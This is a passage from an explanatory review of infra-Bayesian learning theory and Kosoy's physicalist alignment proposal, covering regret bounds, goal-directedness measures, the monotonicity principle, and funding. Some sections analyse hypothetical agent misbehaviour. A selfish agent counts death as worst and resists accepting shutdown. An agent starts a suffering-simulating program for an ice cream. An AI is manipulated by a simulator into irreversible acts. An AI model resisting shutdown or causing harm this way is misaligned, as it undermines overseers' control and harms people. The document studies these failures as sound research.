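The forecasts come from a prediction market, and Appel and Kosoy cite logical induction among their inspirations. Each law has a bettor who profits if the law is true and the forecasts stray outside it. Another bettor always bets that rewards will be lower than forecast. The market needs this pessimist because a forecast can be too high and still be consistent with a true law. Suppose an arm's average reward is at least 0.7 according to a law, the true average is 0.8, and the forecast stays at 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the law, so the law's bettor can't profit from the error, but the pessimist can. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes,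 so nobody can keep profiting and the errors must stay small. With a million laws and a 1% chance of failure, the total inaccuracy is at most about 19, however many rounds the agent plays. Bayesian updating has a similar limit in the classical case.

Appel and Kosoy use the coefficient to determine which classes an agent can learn at a reasonable rate, meaning that total regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. Their algorithm achieves this if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and good enough forecasts are possible. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can. The exact rates are less certain. For example, when the coefficient shrinks like the square root of ε, the upper bound grows like T^(3/4) and the lower bound only like T^(1/2). Foster and colleagues had nearly closed this gap for ordinary hypotheses.

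They also improved two earlier bounds. For the linear bandits in Kosoy's thesis, they reduced the factor Z² to Z, which matches the classical theory. The other bound is for robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each. The previous best bound was of order H² · (S · A · T²)^(1/3), and theirs is of order H · √(S³ · A · T), again ignoring logarithms. The new bound grows more slowly in T but faster in S. One factor of H reflects a different assumption about the size of the rewards. Setting that factor and the constants aside, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷ · A, which is 50 million episodes for 10 states and 5 actions.

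Appel and Kosoy say they do not address computational efficiency. Their algorithm for robust decision processes is not efficient, and they left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T. Such an algorithm exists for zero-sum games, but only if the agent can see its opponent's moves, whereas nobody can see which distribution nature picked. Kosoy's October 2026 paper with Pathak addresses this question for bandits.

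#### How new the results are

Appel and Kosoy present their approach as an extension of robust decision processes, and they use existing fields' terms, such as "robust" models and "imprecise" beliefs. Most earlier work on learning in this setting assumed that each set of distributions was a ball around a known type of centre, and that the agent trained in the central model. These assumptions suit a robot that learns in a simulator before entering a real building, but not an agent that has to learn in the building from the start, or one whose simulator is itself too complex to model. Appel and Kosoy allow convex sets of any shape, and their agent learns from the world it acts in.

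Adversarial reinforcement learning is harder to compare because it uses a different benchmark, usually the best policy in hindsight. For some robust decision processes, regret against that benchmark must grow exponentially with episode length. Appel and Kosoy avoid this by comparing their agent with what it could have guaranteed, which is an easier benchmark to meet.

A more traditional way to handle non-realizability is to keep complete hypotheses and accept a penalty for the distance between the truth and the nearest one. If that distance adds 0.01 to the loss each round, the total penalty is 100 over 10,000 rounds, and the average penalty never falls. Appel and Kosoy object that bounds with such a penalty usually need a hypothesis that is roughly right in every state, whereas realistic approximations tend to fail outside a limited region. An infra-Bayesian law can be exactly true in that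 region and leave what happens elsewhere unspecified.

The work on grains of truth, including the limit-computable construction of 2025, is instead an attempt to restore realizability. This gives stronger conclusions about agents who face one another, but only for agents that no real machine could run. Appel and Kosoy's market is computable when there are finitely many laws and outcomes. It is more usable for a designer who can't describe the other party completely, and it includes theorems that were not available before.

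### Predictions that leave room

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), which appeared at COLT 2026, removes both actions and probabilities from the learning problem. In each round, a learner sees an input, predicts a set of possible labels, and then sees one label. A hypothesis assigns each input a set of allowed labels. The learner's prediction is correct if it includes the label that appears and contains no label that the true hypothesis forbids. For instance, if a Python file begins with "2=", the next character has to be another "=". After "2==", many characters are possible, but "#" is not. A learner that allowed every character would always include the one that appeared, but it would make a mistake whenever the syntax ruled any character out.

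Kosoy proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over N rounds stays constant, grows like the square root of N, or equals N, depending on the class of hypotheses. In ordinary online learning, only the constant and linear cases occur.

A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose one unknown input always gets the label 1, while every other input may get either 0 or 1. If the learner keeps predicting "0 or 1" for the special input, it makes a mistake every time but never finds out, because a 1 is consistent with that prediction. Over 10,000 rounds, it can instead predict "0 or 1" for each input until that input has appeared 100 times with only 1s, and predict 1 from then on. It is too cautious about the special input at most 100 times. It can also be too bold about an ordinary input, but only once per input, because the 0 that proves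 it wrong also shows that the input can get either label. Each such mistake requires 100 earlier rounds with that input, so there are at most 100 of them. The total is at most 200 mistakes, or twice the square root of the number of rounds.

Vague hypotheses can make learning much slower. With a class of 1,000 hypotheses, the best learner makes at most about 10 mistakes in ordinary online learning but can make 999 in ambiguous learning. Kosoy's results also require a finite set of labels and a true hypothesis in the class. The second assumption is weaker than classical realizability because the hypothesis need only be a partial description. Her first attempts to remove it suggested that the usual methods do not work here.

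The three-way pattern was already known from apple tasting, a problem in which a learner predicts 0 or 1 and sees the true label only when it predicts 1. Kosoy proved that every apple-tasting problem translates into an ambiguous one with the same minimum number of mistakes, which explains why the two patterns agree. She credits the learning theorist Shay Moran with suggesting that she look at apple tasting. In this case, work motivated by infra-Bayesianism generalized an existing theory.

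Other learning theorists have reached similar mathematics by starting from language models, where a prompt has many acceptable completions. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), the learner gives a single answer and makes a mistake if that answer is unacceptable. In one version, it sees an acceptable answer after each round but not whether its own was acceptable. Their algorithm for this version and Kosoy's algorithm both keep a separate count of mistakes for each hypothesis that is still possible, because the learner can't tell which of its predictions were wrong. Their survey of related work discusses several papers on sets of correct labels, but not Kosoy's.

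Pour and colleagues also found that learning can fail in the non-realizable case, where no hypothesis has to be true. In their example, there are three labels and three hypotheses, each of which rejects a different label. If the learner sees only one acceptable label per round, its regret over T rounds is at least T/9, so it never catches up with the best hypothesis. If it sees all the acceptable labels, it can keep its regret below 1.6 for any number of rounds. Kosoy's difficulty with the non-realizable case may have a similar cause.

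COLT has accepted two papers, which means specialists found the mathematics worth publishing. Matolcsi could not report that in 2023. There is little sign so far that outside theorists are building on the mathematics.

### Fast prediction without laws

In 2026 Kosoy turned to predictors that are broad in scope, fast, and provably accurate all at once. Solomonoff induction is broad and has strong guarantees, but no computer can run it. Deep learning is fast and works in many domains, but theorists can prove few strong bounds on its mistakes. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy 2026), released in March, uses tools from stringology, the study of algorithms on strings of symbols.

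Her main algorithm cuts a sequence into pieces, each of which is the longest possible copy of something that appeared earlier. This is the first step of LZ77, a classic method of data compression. To predict the next symbol, the algorithm finds every earlier place where the current piece occurs and takes a vote on what came next. A wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the voters. The algorithm therefore makes at most 1 + log₂ n mistakes per piece in a sequence of n symbols, and at most

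m · (1 + log₂ n)

mistakes in a sequence of m pieces.

The coin with doubling runs is an easy case for this method. Its first 20 runs contain 1,048,575 tosses but only 39 pieces, so the algorithm makes at most 819 mistakes. The Bayesian who believed in a fixed bias would favour the wrong face about 350,000 times. The algorithm also works directly on the compressed sequence, so its memory use and computing time per step stay small when the sequence is highly repetitive.

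*Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, July 2026) covers sequences in which a small automaton can work out any symbol by reading the digits of its position from right to left. It also introduces a broader measure of repetition that compares symbols at regular intervals. For that measure, Kosoy found a polynomial-time algorithm that makes on the order of m · log n mistakes, where m is now the sequence's complexity under the new measure, but no useful limit on the algorithm's memory. She planned to get such a limit in a sequel by weakening the measure, and a third paper in the series followed in September.

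The algorithms and bounds in the March and July papers use no infra-Bayesian ideas, such as laws, credal sets or worst-case choices. The learner predicts one symbol at a time and takes no actions. The papers belong to Kosoy's wider learning-theoretic agenda and count for infra-Bayesianism only indirectly. Kosoy describes her measures of repetition as candidates for a tractable version of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that generates a sequence and the basis of Solomonoff's prior. A similar measure for laws, which neither paper attempts to develop, might provide the rich but tractable prior that she assumed in her reply to Matolcsi.

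## Whether infra-Bayesianism yields a usable definition of an agent and its goals

A regret bound assumes a boundary between the agent and its environment, and a loss function for the agent to minimize. A proof that an AI system is aligned with a person must also define which things in the world are agents and what a particular agent wants. Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism as a basis for such definitions, and Kosoy then built an alignment proposal on it.

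### Describing the world without an observer at the centre

AIXI describes the world in terms of its own actions and observations, whereas the laws of physics describe particles or fields. To use those laws, AIXI would need bridge rules, which locate its hardware among the particles and translate their states into observations, such as the pixel values from a camera. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel argue that these rules probably take longer to write down than the laws of physics, which undermines the case for preferring short hypotheses.

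In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview by Daniel Filan, Kosoy gives the example of someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera. The AI might suspect that ordinary physics holds only until every pixel goes black, and that a constant of nature then changes. "Every pixel is black" is a short description for an agent that models the world in pixels. If the exception adds 20 bits, a simplicity prior gives this hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics, and no observation counts against it until the camera goes dark. An agent that models the world in particles would need an enormous description to single out that camera, so it would give the hypothesis almost no weight.

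Bridge rules take a fixed number of bits to specify, so a defender of AIXI could reply that the agent makes only a limited number of mistakes in learning them. Kosoy and Appel answer that this holds for prediction but not for action. An agent that has to guess a 30-bit password may need about a billion attempts.

They also describe a stranger danger, that a superintelligence in some hypothetical universe could simulate the AI's surroundings in a way that makes the bridge rules very short. The AI might become convinced that it lives in one of these simulations, and the simulator could then induce it to do something irreversible in the real world.

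### Which programs the universe runs

A physicalist hypothesis covers physics and mathematics together. It is essentially a credal set over pairs (y, x), where y is a list that gives an output for every program the agent considers and x is a state of the physical universe. Most of the lists are wrong, but an agent can't rule out the ones in which 7 × 9 is 16 until it has done the calculation. Different hypotheses may describe physics in different terms, such as atoms in one and fields in another.

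Let α be the set of all lists that fit the physical facts. A program is running if every list in α gives it the same output. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) uses 7 × 9 as an example. If one list in α gives 16 as the answer and another gives 42, nothing in the universe can depend on the answer. So nobody has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

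Kosoy and Appel use the term "bridge transform" for the step from a hypothesis to the possible sets α. The rule is simple for a hypothesis that only lists which pairs are possible.

(y, α, x) is possible if y is in α and (y′, x) is possible for every y′ in α.

Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is on exactly when the output is 1. If the lamp is on, every list in α must have the output 1, so the program is running. The program need not be running if the lamp would be on regardless of the output, because α may then contain both lists with output 0 and lists with output 1.

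Probabilities give intermediate cases. When the agent is completely uncertain about the output, Kosoy and Appel proved that

P(program not running) ≤ 1 − d,

where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions over physical states, one for each output. If the lamp is on 90% of the time for output 1 and 20% of the time for output 0, then d is 0.7. The program therefore runs with a probability of at least 70%.

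This only works with Knightian uncertainty. A Bayesian who assigns each output a probability of 50% can't also allow one of them a probability of 100%, so swapping outputs contradicts the hypothesis and α shrinks to a single list. Kosoy told a reader that the transform then implies that nearly every program is always running. This is one of the few places where an alignment concept needs infra-Bayesian mathematics rather than just benefiting from it.

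The main evidence for the definition is that applying the transform again to its own result changes nothing, and that a more precise hypothesis never gives a vaguer answer about what is running. But other definitions might have equally good properties. Ogren suggests looking for a list of properties that only one transform satisfies, but nobody has found such a list yet.

### How the agent finds itself

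The agent knows its own source code, so it can look for itself in a hypothetical universe as it would look for any other program. Let G(h) be the program that computes the agent's action after history h. If G(h) is running somewhere, the agent exists there and has observed h. The agent doesn't need a bridge rule, because it expects to see whatever inputs its code receives.

To evaluate a policy π, the agent keeps only the cases in which G(h) matches the action π prescribes for every history h that really occurs. A history counts as real only if the agent's code also ran at each earlier step. Without this condition, the agent would be responsible for copies with false memories and could not learn, because learning requires trusting one's memory. The agent then applies the usual worst-case rule. Kosoy and Appel described this treatment of policies as tentative because they had only one result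 supporting it.

They also checked the theory in worlds with a clear boundary between agent and environment. The physicalist agent expects the same loss there as an ordinary infra-Bayesian one, provided no predictor acts on what the agent would do in other circumstances and the agent can't simulate itself. With such predictors, the two theories can give different results, because a selfish physicalist agent counts a simulation of itself as its own experience. The earlier results on Newcomb's problem and similar cases therefore don't automatically apply to physicalist agents.

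In this theory, values attach to computations, not to physical states. An agent that wants diamonds, for example, cares whether the universe runs the calculations that describe diamonds in some chosen theory of physics. Every agent's loss function therefore has the same inputs, namely the outputs of programs and which programs are running. Two agents have the same goals if they have the same loss function. Ogren points out that even this comparison is hard to define for agents like AIXI, whose goals refer to their own observations.

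Kosoy and Appel suggest that a person's values might similarly refer to a "theory of people" implicit in the brain, but nobody has written such a theory down. Even for diamonds, they left open what to do if the chosen theory of physics involves chance.

### Measuring how strongly a program pursues a goal

A shared format for goals does not reveal which goal a given program has. Kosoy's measure compares what the program does with what a randomly chosen policy would do in its place. *PreDCA*, a blogger's summary of one of her talks, gives the version for a utility function U:

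g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)].

Here G* is the policy that program G follows, π is a policy drawn at random from a baseline distribution, and U(π) is the expected utility if the program followed π instead. If one in 1,024 random policies does at least as well as the program, g is 10.

By itself, g gives a high score to silly goals. A table is extremely good at being exactly the table it is. Kosoy therefore subtracts K(U), the Kolmogorov complexity of the utility function, and the result measures how strongly the program acts as an agent with that goal:

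g(G | U) − K(U).

For example, suppose a robot turns left or right at each of 20 forks in a maze, and only one route leads to the exit. The robot takes that route, so about one random policy in a million does as well, and g is 20. If "reach the exit" takes 8 bits to specify, it scores 20 − 8 = 12. "Make exactly these 20 turns" also has a g of 20, but it takes about 20 bits to specify, so it scores about 0. Under this measure, a goal's probability is proportional to 2 to the power of its score, so the robot's goal is about 4,096 times as likely to be reaching the exit as making those exact turns.

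This answers Armstrong and Mindermann's well-known objection that behaviour alone cannot reveal a utility function, because any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. The complexity penalty rules out such contrived utility functions, but it may also rule out the correct one. Suppose a person's full values take 600 bits to specify and have a g of 800, while a crude substitute takes 100 bits and has a g of 400. After the penalty, the substitute scores 300 and the full values score 200. The measure favours the more complicated values only if the person's behaviour serves them well enough that the gain in g exceeds the extra description length.

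A related version in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* searches over utility functions and priors together. Kosoy showed that it has a few simple properties, such as depending little on the programming language used to measure complexity, and left most other questions open. She conjectured that a policy that is ideal for two different utility functions determines them up to a local change of scale. That conjecture was false as stated, though she thinks other versions might be true. Nobody can apply the measure exactly to a real program because no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity.

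### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy's proposal uses these definitions to specify what an AI should do. An earlier version was called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would take the following steps.

1. Work out which programs are running, and use the measure of goal-directedness to decide which of them are agents.
2. Find the user among these agents.
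3. Discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one.
4. Infer the user's utility function.

The AI then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, using the utility function of the user in each hypothesis. These steps define the goal and are not an algorithm, but Kosoy hopes that a practical algorithm could approximate them.

The AI finds its user by looking for causes and effects between programs. One agent affects another if a different choice by the first would have changed the second's inputs. In the earlier version, the user had to be a precursor, meaning an agent who could have prevented the AI from existing. The user's g also had to be in the human range, to exclude superintelligent impostors. In the later version, the AI starts up in a room with the user, who can see its output while it watches the user through a camera, so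 the two affect each other more quickly and directly than either affects anyone else. The room must contain no other agent, and Kosoy compares the danger to the film *The Fly*, in which an insect gets into a scientist's machine.

The AI serves the user's goals as they were before it started running, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants. Because the theory treats the user as a program, the AI can also consider what the user would have done in situations that never arose. However, many programs would produce the same observed behaviour but might act differently in those situations. *PreDCA* proposes choosing the program that scores highest on its measure of agency, but there is no behaviour in those situations to check the measure against.

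Kosoy also points out that the AI can infer a utility function almost perfectly only from an agent that pursues it almost perfectly, and such an agent needs no help. With an ordinary person, errors in the inferred goals might cancel out the benefit of pursuing them more competently. She suggests giving the AI an advantage that doesn't depend on better inference, such as a faster computer for thinking through the same problems.

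For Kosoy, an AI is aligned if it maximizes the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. The AI's beliefs therefore have to match the user's, apart from what it learns from extra evidence. She conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe will come to similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. For example, if someone simulates Alice to deceive her while Bob is in the same room, the simulation has to include Bob, so he should think he is as likely to be in a simulation as Alice thinks she is. But the conjecture is still informal, and Kosoy notes that physicalism has no real update rule, so the agents' later beliefs aren't well defined in general. The conjecture also applies to a human user only if humans are physicalist agents, which she considers unclear.

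| Part of the proposal | Proved or defined | Still hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Which programs run | The bridge transform and its basic properties, mostly for finite sets | That this is the right definition |
| Which programs are agents | The measure of goal-directedness and a few simple properties | That it finds people and excludes everything else |
| Who the user is | An informal description | That exactly one person fits it |
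| What the user wants | A formula for scoring utility functions | That the best-scoring one represents the user's values |
| Whether the AI shares the user's beliefs | Nothing | The conjecture about agreement |
| Whether the AI can learn all this | Nothing | A suitable definition of regret, and bounds on it |

Nobody has proved that an AI built this way would act as its user wants, even under idealized assumptions. In 2023 Kosoy called the proposal informal and fairly speculative, and did not present it as the main reason for her research. She valued it partly as an example of how the theory might eventually lead to a full solution.

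### Why suffering could not make a world worse

The original theory had a more basic problem, which Kosoy and Appel called the monotonicity principle. An agent always acts as if running more programs could never make the world worse. Its designers can write a loss function that penalizes suffering, but the penalty doesn't change what the agent does.

The bridge transform causes this. When the lamp was on regardless of the program's output, α could contain both outputs, meaning the program is not running. But the rule also allows α to contain only the true output, meaning the program is running somewhere out of sight. The transform can therefore establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't. Murphy can assume that any program is running, and will do so whenever that is bad for the agent.

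Suppose program T simulates a person in pain, and the agent assigns a value of −10 to T running. The agent can press a button that starts T and also gives a child an ice cream, which the agent values at 1.

| | Value if T is not running | Value if T is running | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | Impossible | −9 | −9 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The agent presses the button because it assumes that T is running anyway, which leaves the ice cream as the only difference between its options. Changing the value of T to −1,000 doesn't alter the choice, because the agent then compares −999 with −1,000. If T simulated a happy person instead, the agent would assume that T wasn't running and would have a reason to start it.

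Kosoy and Appel proved the general result, which in terms of value V is that the agent behaves as if each α had the value

min V(α′), taken over every possible α′ that is contained in α.

A smaller set of lists fixes more outputs, so it represents a universe that runs more programs. In the example, "T is not running" and "T is running" both have an effective value of −10.

The consequences for a selfish agent are just as odd. Kosoy gives the example of an agent that can experience only a red room or a green room. Having neither experience must be the worst outcome and having both must be the best, even if the agent hates green. More generally, death is the worst thing that can happen to such an agent, and an extra copy of it never makes the outcome worse. The original paper's loss function for selfish agents counts only the copy that does best. Kosoy and Appel note that this also makes it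 harder to get a selfish agent to accept shutdown.

People don't value things this way. Most would prefer that a world containing only torture not exist. About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the "strongest objection" to it, and wrote that every solution she knew "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet".

#### Whether ordinary infra-Bayesianism has the same problem

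Matolcsi argued that the problem does not depend on physicalism. He assumed only that the badness of torturing identical copies of a person in the same way grows less than proportionally with the number of copies. If an infra-Bayesian agent's laws leave open what happens inside quarks, it may assume that a vast number of copies are already suffering there, and so that torturing one more hardly matters.

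For example, suppose the badness of n copies of a tortured person is the square root of n. The first copy adds 1. If a million copies already exist, another adds only about 0.0005, so an ice cream worth 0.001 outweighs it. Murphy doesn't fill the quarks with ice cream, because that would help the agent. A Bayesian with the same values might also suspect that the universe contains many hidden copies, but would have no reason to expect more torture than ice cream.

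Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's laws allow anything to be happening somewhere. Physicalism included that assumption, but an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent may also have a law that excludes hidden copies. In the button example, suppose the agent assigns probability w to such a law and 1 − w to T possibly running already. Pressing is then worth −9 and not pressing is worth −10(1 − w), so the agent does not press the button if w is above 0.1.

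Her reply shows that Matolcsi's conclusion is not inevitable, but it leaves the agent's designers with an awkward choice. Copies that leave no trace produce no evidence, so the agent can never learn whether the law is true, and how much it cares about suffering will depend on a number the designers put into the prior.

### The remedies and what they cost

Kosoy and Appel listed four responses in 2021, roughly from most to least plausible.

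They first suggested that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but that humans are not perfect physicalists. Humans would then need a different theory, one that gives each person a special place in their own picture of the world. This is a problem for Physicalist Superimitation, because the AI would have to translate the user's goals into a form that cannot express harm. Kosoy thought that "maybe" this wouldn't matter much, since the AI would have little incentive to run the harmful programs when it could use the same resources to create happiness. Matolcsi strongly opposed relying on this argument. As the ice cream example shows, even a tiny benefit is enough reason to run such a program when the harm counts for nothing. Kosoy also considered an AI that reasons from the user's point of view instead of its own, but had only a rough sketch of how that would work.

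Another possibility was that the mathematics was wrong. One could keep only the largest sets α that the bridge transform allows, so that a program counts as running only when the physical facts require it. Kosoy and Appel rejected this change because it conflicted with their rules for making a hypothesis more detailed. A description of a room's furniture may show no sign of a program, while a description of its atoms reveals a chip in the wall running it. Under the proposed change, the first description would rule the program out, and the second would contradict it. They expected an agent with this defect to have trouble learning.

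They also suggested that no agent can be certain that death is the end. Someone who prefers death to torture might then believe that something better follows. This saves the principle by attributing to people beliefs that many would deny. The last option was to accept the principle and its consequences.

Kosoy later returned to the second option and found a more careful version, which Ogren published in April 2025 as the conservative bridge transform. It starts from the largest sets α, then adds whatever is needed to make the result consistent. If an agent is wholly uncertain about T's output and the physical state doesn't depend on that output, the agent now concludes that T isn't running. Leaving the button alone is worth 0 and pressing it −9, so the agent leaves it alone. For a selfish agent with several copies, designers can also choose loss functions that don't count only the copy that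 does best.

Under the new transform, learning more can still introduce a possibility that a vaguer hypothesis excluded. Ogren gives an example with a single program, two possible outputs and only one possible state of the universe. An agent with no idea of the output concludes that the program isn't running. If it becomes certain that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running, because in this theory nobody can know an output that nothing has computed. This defect was one of the reasons Kosoy and Appel rejected the simpler version in 2021.

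Kosoy now calls the solution "seemingly satisfactory", and it removes the claim that no agent can object to suffering. Nobody knows whether it harms learning, because there is still no theory of learning for physicalist agents. It also doesn't completely answer Matolcsi, because although the new theory permits hypotheses that rule out hidden suffering, an agent whose hypotheses all leave open what happens in unseen parts of the universe would still press the button.

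### Who uses the definitions

Almost all the work on physicalism comes from Kosoy and people close to her. Ogren is her husband and credits her with all the mathematics in his article. Gergely Szűcs, who has also worked on other parts of her agenda, applied the theory to quantum mechanics. Outsiders have explained and criticized the ideas, and *PreDCA* suggests that parts of the proposal might be useful elsewhere. When another group planned a project on it, Kosoy advised them to start with one small step, because real-world demonstrations would take many people many years. No outside researcher appears to have used the bridge transform or the measure of goal-directedness to prove a theorem or test an AI system.

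Some of the problems may also be solvable without physicalism. Kosoy's agenda includes a separate theory of hidden rewards, in which an ordinary agent cares about things it can't observe. Szűcs has been developing this theory, and Ogren acknowledges substantial progress on it. He still favours physicalism because it addresses several problems at once, including some it wasn't designed for, and he takes this as evidence that it reflects something deeper about agents. That is a reason to keep working on physicalism, but a proof of alignment would need regret bounds, and he calls their absence the biggest remaining gap.

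Since 2025 Kosoy has called the theory Formal Computational Realism and the proposal Computational Superimitation. Her learning-theory papers of 2025 and 2026 don't develop either one. One reader worried that she and Appel might decide on their own that they had specified alignment correctly and build a superintelligence. Kosoy answered that she does hope to build one on these principles eventually, but only after developing the theory much further and testing its assumptions on small models. She added that she would do so only if other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause.

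## What the work has cost in difficulty, people, money and time

Kosoy wants to develop her theory much further before anyone builds an AI system on it, so infra-Bayesianism will take years more work on top of the six already spent. Radical probabilism has taken much less effort. Anyone who knows Bayes' rule can follow most of Demski's essays and check the betting arguments by hand. Logical induction takes more mathematics, but nobody has to finish it before using the ideas.

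### Learning the theory

When Appel and Kosoy presented infra-Bayesianism in August 2020, they warned that their posts had "the math textbook issue", meaning that each new concept builds on the last and nobody could take them all in at one sitting. They organized a group reading on a chat server where people could ask questions. adamShimi, who published a guide in January 2021, also found the posts very dense. He thought Appel and Kosoy explained the intuition behind each idea well. He attributed the difficulty to the complexity of the theory itself and to links to earlier research that the posts mentioned only briefly or left implicit. He advised readers who wanted the details to set aside between two hours and an afternoon for his guide alone, and he was not sure that he understood every result.

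The general theory needs measure theory and functional analysis, which extend probability and linear algebra to infinite spaces, because an agent's history can go on forever. adamShimi had trouble keeping up even while going back and forth between what he put at twenty Wikipedia pages. With finitely many outcomes, most of this machinery disappears. An affine measure, the scaled distribution with a constant that the update rule uses, is then just a short list of numbers. Suppose there are two outcomes, with payoffs of 1 and 0, and the list is 0.3 and 0.2 for the scaled probabilities and 0.4 for the constant. Its value is

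0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 = 0.7.

The agent does the same sum for every list in its set and takes the lowest answer.

Aryal and colleagues built their program in this finite setting. Fourteen of them share equal credit, and they worked with one mentor through SPAR, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. Their project is good evidence that people outside Kosoy's circle can learn and use the finite theory. But the project came only in 2026, and they remark that researchers had done comparatively little to turn the mathematics into working agents.

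The newer parts are harder to learn. LessWrong estimates a reading time of 42 minutes for the main article on infra-Bayesian physicalism and 46 for its proofs, but few people could follow the mathematics that quickly. *Agent Foundations*, MATS's description of a course Kosoy taught in a training programme for alignment researchers, lists the tools as computational learning theory and algorithmic information theory. The first is the study of what algorithms can learn and how quickly, and the second is the study of shortest programs, which Solomonoff's prior relies on.

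Kosoy's group knew it had a problem communicating infra-Bayesianism, and in March 2022 it advertised a job for someone to help. One person who replied had given up after four of the original posts, then searched for a video lecture and found none. In March 2023 someone offered $500 in a forum post for an explanation in the language of game theory. Kosoy published a reading list that November and video lectures in October 2024. Appel planned a "living textbook" that he would keep rewriting as the theory improved. When someone putting together a curriculum asked to see it, he recommended his exercises instead, which let a reader reinvent a good part of the theory.

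Appel and Kosoy now recommend Brittany Gelb's 2025 series, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, as the introduction to the theory. It starts with the motivation, including the bets that exploit a Bayesian, then teaches ordinary reinforcement learning before generalizing it, in a deliberately simple mathematical setting. Appel and Kosoy advise against starting with their own posts, which use obsolete notation. But some results appear only in those posts, so anyone who wants the whole theory has to read them eventually.

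Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper on regret bounds was also written for readers who know neither infra-Bayesianism nor logical induction. Under *New Paper*, Kosoy's announcement of it, one reader still asked for more explanation, and Kosoy answered that the first 13 pages explain all the results and the rest is proofs. Another reader tried to restate the algorithm as a story about a firm that trades shares, and learned that he was roughly right but had several details wrong.

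Some of the difficulty may have been avoidable. In 1993 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent update rule, stated in terms of preferences between actions, as Kosoy has acknowledged. An economist could have learned a central part of the theory without the new vocabulary.

The difficulty also makes it hard to tell why few researchers have taken up the framework. They may have ignored it because it would not help them, or because they would have needed months to find out whether it would. A sympathetic reader compared it with Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, which existed in the 1980s but took decades to become widely known. The comparison is a fair reason not to dismiss a theory for being obscure after six years, but decades would be too long if alignment has to be solved within ten years.

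### A team of two

Kosoy leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), and her doctoral research at the Technion is the same work. In an undated funding request on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, Kosoy gave the team as herself and Appel and put the past year's spending at about $400,000. The money came from five sources:

- the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research
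- a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them decides where it goes
- the Long-Term Future Fund
- MIRI
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund paid Kosoy directly and not through CORAL.

Kosoy asked for about a year's salary and costs for a third researcher, and the request raised nothing. This is weak evidence about the quality of the research, since larger funders were already paying for it, but it does mean that no donor on the site thought a third researcher worth even a small contribution. Kosoy listed three ways the project might fail, including not finding anyone suitable and hiring someone who turned out not to be skilled enough.

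Kosoy's earlier recruiting suggests these worries were realistic. She advertised for a mathematician in April 2022, announced a prize with a fast track into alignment research that September, taught the MATS course after a call for applicants in October 2023, and asked in February 2025 who would be interested in a mentorship programme. In mid-2025 ALTER, the Israeli non-profit that had housed her research, reported that the team had become a separate organization with new funding. Kosoy was mentoring one researcher, Matthias Mayer, and collaborating with another, Jean-Marie Droz. But Gergely Szűcs, who had been developing the theory of hidden rewards, had decided to leave for interests outside mathematics and alignment, and one resignation can stop a whole line of work in a group this small.

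About half a dozen people appear to have contributed mathematical results. They include Kosoy and Appel; Szűcs and Pathak, who have extended the theory in particular directions; and Matolcsi, who worked out much of the comparison with classical learning theory for his review. Others, such as Gelb and Ogren, have mainly explained the theory.

In mid-2026 ALTER reported that funding from the UK's AI Security Institute, ARIA and the large American grantmaker Open Philanthropy would support Kosoy and her team at CORAL until about the end of 2027.

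Radical probabilism does not appear to have had its own organization, budget or hiring round. The closest thing to a hiring round was *Seeking Collaborators*, a call that Demski published in 2024 for help with a related problem, "tiling". The problem is how to design an agent that would trust a successor built on the same principles. A colleague had already proved a limited result of this kind for agents based on logical induction, and Demski hoped to improve on it considerably. Radical probabilism has otherwise taken little more than part of one researcher's time.

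### How much time remains

In the April 2025 discussion of her programme, Kosoy thought researchers probably had more than 15 years left. Many forecasters now expect far less time, some only a few years. If the shortest forecasts are right, little time will remain when CORAL's present funding runs out around the end of 2027.

The disagreement matters because most of the benefit of Kosoy's programme would come at the end. A half-finished theory of agents can't support a proof that a system is aligned. Suppose the theory needs twelve more years and would then have a 5% chance of yielding an alignment method that works. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of having those twelve years would put the overall chance of success at 3%. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of having them would put it at 0.25%, even though the two agree about the mathematics. These figures are illustrative,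 but much of the argument over whether foundational work is worthwhile has this form.

Demski has been drawn to both views. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, he said that his estimate of when superintelligence would arrive depended heavily on whom he had talked with last. His median was decades away after talking with Benson-Tilsen, who had also worked on logical induction, but less than ten years away after talking with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. He had lately leaned towards the shorter estimate. Benson-Tilsen argued that people neglect plans that need a long time to work.

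That argument is a better defence of Kosoy's programme than her 15-year estimate, because it holds even if a long wait is unlikely. If most money and talent goes to plans for the next three years, even a modest chance of a longer wait can justify spending $400,000 a year on the alternative. It is harder to justify using years of a gifted mathematician's time if they could do something more urgent.

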